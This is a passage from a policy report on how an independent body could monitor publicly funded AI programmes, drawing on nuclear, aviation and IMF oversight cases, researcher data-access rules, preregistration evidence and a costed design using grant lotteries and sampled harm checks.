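Several older bodies faced the same conflict between promoting an activity and reporting on it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the reactors. In the mid-1960s it had a national laboratory update a 1957 study of the worst accident a reactor could have. The draft put the possible death toll at up to 45,000, compared with 3,400 in the original. The commission withheld the draft until 1973, when critics obtained it under freedom of information law. Until then, the public record contained only the lower number, even though the scientists had done their work honestly.

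In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to another agency. The new regulator was more willing to correct the record. In January 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the summary of a large reactor risk study, begun by its predecessor, after outside reviewers criticised the summary. But two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident found traces of the old promotional attitude in the regulator, which had inherited many of the old commission's staff. Separation also had a practical drawback, because the national laboratories went to the promotional agency and the regulator had to buy much of its research from them.

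Congress made a much smaller change to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in 1996 and killed 110 people, Congress removed "promoting" civil aviation from the agency's legal duties and made safety its highest priority, but it left "encouraging" civil aviation in the law. In 2003 the agency began a customer service initiative that told inspectors to treat airlines as customers. In 2008 two inspectors told Congress that a supervisor had let Southwest Airlines keep flying dozens of aircraft that were overdue for checks for cracks. The FAA kept its access to airlines under the new wording, but the change did little to distance the agency from them. Merely deleting "boost" from the Commission's description of the observatory would probably have a similar effect.

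NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation is a more encouraging case. The FAA started the scheme in 1975 but soon accepted that pilots would be reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over in 1976. Its staff can phone whoever sent a report for details, then remove anything that would identify them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The system now receives about 100,000 reports a year, up from a few thousand in its early years, though electronic forms and airlines' own schemes account for much of the growth.

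Anonymity also makes these reports hard to use as statistics. Once NASA has removed the names, nobody can return to a case or match it with other records. NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is.

NASA tried to fill that gap by surveying more than 20,000 randomly chosen pilots by telephone between 2001 and 2004, and about 80% of those it approached took part. When the Associated Press asked for the results, NASA refused, writing in 2007 that they could damage public confidence in airlines and the airlines' commercial welfare. NASA's administrator then rejected this reason before Congress, and the agency released a redacted version on the last day of the year. Outside reviewers later found faults in the data, but those faults justified publishing the data with a warning rather than withholding them. NASA had no regulatory duties and had collected nearly ideal evidence,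 yet it was able to withhold the results because no rule required it to publish them.

The International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, has had an Independent Evaluation Office since 2001. The office works inside the Fund but doesn't answer to its management. The Fund's board appoints the director for a single six-year term, and the director can't take a staff job there afterwards. In 2011 the office concluded that the Fund had given few clear warnings before the 2008 financial crisis, partly because of groupthink among its economists. The Fund's management probably wouldn't have published that criticism of itself.

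The office has a legal right to nearly all of the Fund's information. But when it examined the Fund's loans to Greece, Ireland and Portugal in 2016, it reported that staff had prepared many documents outside the usual channels, that some records on sensitive matters couldn't be found, and that it sometimes couldn't establish who had made a decision. A right of access is only useful if the records exist, so an AI monitoring body should specify which records a programme must create.

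None of these cases has a comparison group, and the reforms of nuclear and aviation regulation followed public alarm that might have made any agency more careful. The cases also aren't a random sample of reforms, because people remember them for the dramatic events involved. Still, the evidence that separation helps is strongest where the new host controlled publication or had no power to punish, and weakest where only the mandate's wording changed.

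### Access to company data

A monitoring body that is independent of government still depends on AI companies for usage data. The UK's AI Economics Institute gets this data by voluntary agreement. This is quick because it needs no new law, and companies may share more with a partner than with an inspector. But a company that dislikes the published results can supply less data the next year, and the institute's staff will know this when they write their reports.

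The EU's Digital Services Act is a possible model for compulsory access. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to request data that these companies don't publish, in the following way:

1. A researcher applies to the national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who pays for the work, and promise to publish the results free of charge.
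2. The regulator decides whether the project meets the conditions and, if so, orders the platform to give access.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on two grounds. Either it doesn't have the data, or access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to supply what the researcher needs.

A company can dispute how it provides the data but can't choose the researcher or veto the research question. The European Commission can fine a company that refuses to provide the data. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which a related duty requires.

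The EU's Digital Services Act would need changes before researchers could use it to get data on AI usage. It grants access only for research into systemic risks to the EU, such as illegal content or threats to elections, so a study of how many accountants use chatbots probably wouldn't qualify. It also covers an AI company only if the European Commission designates one of the company's services as a large platform or search engine. Chatbot conversations can be far more private than social network posts. A new law could protect that privacy by having researchers send their code to run on the company's computers and take away only totals, each covering at least, say, 20 people. Goodger and Wierzbicka want rules that require access for researchers so that somebody can check what firms say about their AI use.

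AI companies have also begun to give outside evaluators access, mostly to assess safety. Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights. OpenAI (2026) followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

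| Arrangement | Who decides on access | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Economics Institute | The company | Whatever it doesn't volunteer |
| Researchers under the Digital Services Act | A national regulator | Only the form of access is negotiable, on two grounds |
| METR at Anthropic | The company | Narrow passages of a report |
| OpenAI's four assessors | The company | Anything outside the agreed scope, and confidential information |

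Even narrow redactions can remove important evidence. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. Readers could see METR's conclusion but had to trust much of its reasoning. That is still much better than trusting Anthropic alone, since METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

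Delays can distort a record even if every report is eventually published. Suppose assessors finish one report a month and a company asks for a three-month delay only when a report is unfavourable. Each quarterly bulletin covering the reports finished in that quarter would then contain only favourable ones. The unfavourable reports would appear later, when a newer model was already on sale. The simplest remedy is to hold every report for the same length of time, so that a delay reveals nothing about the findings and favours nobody. The monitoring body should also agree on the permitted reasons for redaction beforehand, and state in each report how many passages the company removed and for which reason.

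### Rules for publication

A monitoring body selects evidence too, because it chooses what to study and what to release. If it runs 20 studies and publishes the 14 with interesting results, its readers get a biased record.

The body can register each study before it has any results. The entry should state the question, sampling frame, planned sample size, main outcome, method of analysis and publication date, and every edit should leave a trace. Anyone can then compare the register with the publications and ask what happened to any registered study that was not published. The rule should apply to a questionnaire sent to hospitals as well as to a randomised trial. The body can still explore data freely, as long as it labels the resulting findings as exploratory.

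A monitoring body also needs to fix its release dates in advance. Statistical offices commonly announce theirs months ahead, so that nobody can hold back a bad figure until after an election. In July 2017 the UK's Office for National Statistics went further and stopped showing ministers its figures up to 24 hours before publication. The Horizon Europe call for a generative AI observatory requires the observatory to share its analysis at least twice a year, which is a useful minimum but would still let the winning applicant postpone an awkward result until after a summit.

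The body should publish a null result on the promised date and in the same format as any other result. A ministry about to buy 10,000 licences would benefit from reading "We found no difference in processing times between offices with and without the tool, and can rule out savings above 4%." The report should also cover refusals. If the body asked 12 AI companies for usage data and 5 supplied it, the report should give both numbers and name the 7 that refused, because a company with millions of users can cope with the publicity. For small firms that ignore a survey, a count by size and industry is enough, since naming them would damage their trust for little benefit.

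The body needs a correction policy before it makes its first mistake. It should keep the old version online, state what changed and by how much, and tell everyone who received the original. The Commission took nearly two years to correct the tables in its Horizon 2020 evaluation, and a deadline of a month after somebody confirms an error would be more reasonable. A log of corrections is also evidence of whether the errors were biased. If they were unbiased, about half of the corrections should make AI look better and half worse. If 9 of the first 10 reduce the estimated benefits, the probability of at least 9 doing so by chance is about 1%, and someone should ask why staff weren't catching errors that overstated the programme's benefits.

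### Whether registration changes what gets published

Striking evidence that registration works comes from heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements that a US government institute funded. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8%) did. Only researchers in the later period had to register their trials and declare a main outcome in advance.

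Registration is a plausible cause of much of the drop, though other things changed around the same time. Ordinary treatment improved, for example, which makes it harder for a new drug to show an advantage. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some *other* cardiovascular measure. Without a declared main outcome, the researchers could have presented that measure as the trial's main result, and the later success rate would have looked a lot like the earlier one.

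Registration is less effective when nobody compares the publication with the register. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) checked 147 adequately registered medical trials and found that 31% had still published a different main outcome from the one they registered. The researchers could tell whether the change favoured a statistically significant result in 23 of these trials, and in 19 it did.

Registration can also be too vague to restrict anybody. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 16,000 test results from randomised trials in economics. It found no evidence that registration alone reduced selective reporting, but there was less of it in trials that also had a detailed analysis plan. Part of this difference may arise because researchers who write detailed plans are more careful anyway.

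Under the strongest version of the rule, a journal accepts a study before anyone knows the results. Psychologists call these articles *registered reports*. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology articles but in only 44% of 71 registered reports. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas or for repeating doubtful studies, so the gap may overstate its effect, but the ideas would have to differ enormously to explain all 52 points. A monitoring body can copy this by committing in writing, before fieldwork begins, to publish the study.

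These rules need somebody to enforce them. US law requires many clinical trials to post their results on a public register within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that of 4,209 trials whose results were due, 41% had posted them on time and 64% had posted them at all. The government could have fined heavily for noncompliance but hadn't fined anyone. A funder of AI projects has an easier option, which is to withhold the last 10% of a grant until the results arrive, whatever they are.

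### A specimen design

Suppose the EU or a large country runs a programme that receives 6,000 applications a year for AI projects and funds 2,000. The numbers below are a rough estimate of what producing unbiased evidence would require.

**1. Registering every application.** The funding agency records each application when it arrives, including the ones it later rejects. Each entry covers what the system is for, how ambitious the plan is, and what would count as success. The agency also asks applicants for permission to link them to official records. No project gets its first payment until its entry is complete, so the list of funded projects has no gaps. The register leaves out projects that organisations pay for themselves, so a national survey has to cover those.

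Assessors can usually identify the best and worst proposals, but the ones in the middle are hard to rank. The agency therefore funds the top 1,600 and draws lots among the next 800 for the remaining 400 grants. The Swiss National Science Foundation already draws lots between research proposals that its assessors can't separate. When a New Zealand funder that uses a lottery surveyed its applicants, 63% of those who replied accepted the idea, though they may not be typical of all applicants.

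The 400 lottery losers serve as a comparison group for the 400 winners. One year's lottery can reliably detect an effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation, and four years of lotteries can detect about a tenth. The comparison measures the grant's effect, not the effect of AI tools, because losing firms can still buy AI with their own money. To measure a tool's effect, funded organisations with many offices can randomise the order in which the offices receive it.

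Two years after each grant, the body asks every project whether its system is still running and how many people use it, then follows up a random sample of those that don't answer. Suppose 1,200 projects answer and 800 don't. The body draws 200 of the 800 at random and pursues them by phone and visit, which takes 600 hours at three hours a case. If about a fifth of the 800 still use their system, sampling adds a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either side to the success rate of the whole programme. If 20 of the 200 can't be reached, the body adds a range of 4 percentage points to its estimate to account for them.

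The national statistical office should match the register to records of employment, wages, revenue and closures, for both winners and losers. The monitoring body sees only the resulting tables. This works even for firms that don't reply to emails, including those that have gone bankrupt. Countries differ in what they record and how quickly they allow access, so an EU body should start with the few that have good registers, such as Denmark, and state that the results come from those countries.

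Each year, the monitoring body checks for harm in funded AI systems that make or prepare decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit or a job interview. It draws 40 of these systems at random, giving a higher chance to those that affect more people, and has specialists check 250 random decisions from each. If they find no wrong decisions in a system's sample, the system's true error rate is probably below 1.2%. At six minutes a decision, the 10,000 checks take 1,000 hours. The checks miss people who never reached the system or were harmed later, so the body also adds a few questions to a large household survey.

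The funding agency should keep the register and run the lottery, because it has access to the data, but a separate publisher should analyse and release the results. The publisher could be a statistical office or a unit with the same legal protection as Eurostat, and its head should serve a single fixed term. It should register each study and announce the release date in advance. The agency may check the list of projects for factual errors before the analysis begins, but it should see the results on the same day as everyone else.

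A full-time employee works about 1,600 hours a year, which gives a rough idea of the staff needed:

| Task | Cases a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Register and questionnaires | 6,000 applications | 2 |
| Follow-up of silent projects | 200 | 0.4 |
| Lottery design and analysis | 800 applicants | 1 |
| Linking official data | 6,000 applicants | 2 |
| Harm checks | 10,000 decisions | 0.6 |
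| Publication, study register and corrections | All studies | 2 |
| Total | | 8 |

Eight people at €120,000 each, including overheads, cost a little under €1 million a year, or about 0.1% of the funding for the Apply AI Strategy. Judging by its existing observatories, the Commission might spend a similar amount. The European Commission's *European 5G Observatory "Path to the Digital Decade" (Phase V)* (2026), a tender for tracking the spread of 5G mobile networks, is valued at €600,000, or €300,000 a year if that covers only the initial two-year contract. The European Commission's *European Digital Media Observatory* (2025), a tender for work against disinformation, has an estimated value of €2.56 million.

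A budget of €300,000 would pay for two or three people. They should keep the register, the random follow-up and the separate publisher, and leave the linked data and the harm checks until there is more money. The funding agency should still draw lots from the first year, because this costs almost nothing and somebody can analyse the lottery later as long as the agency keeps the list of winners and losers.
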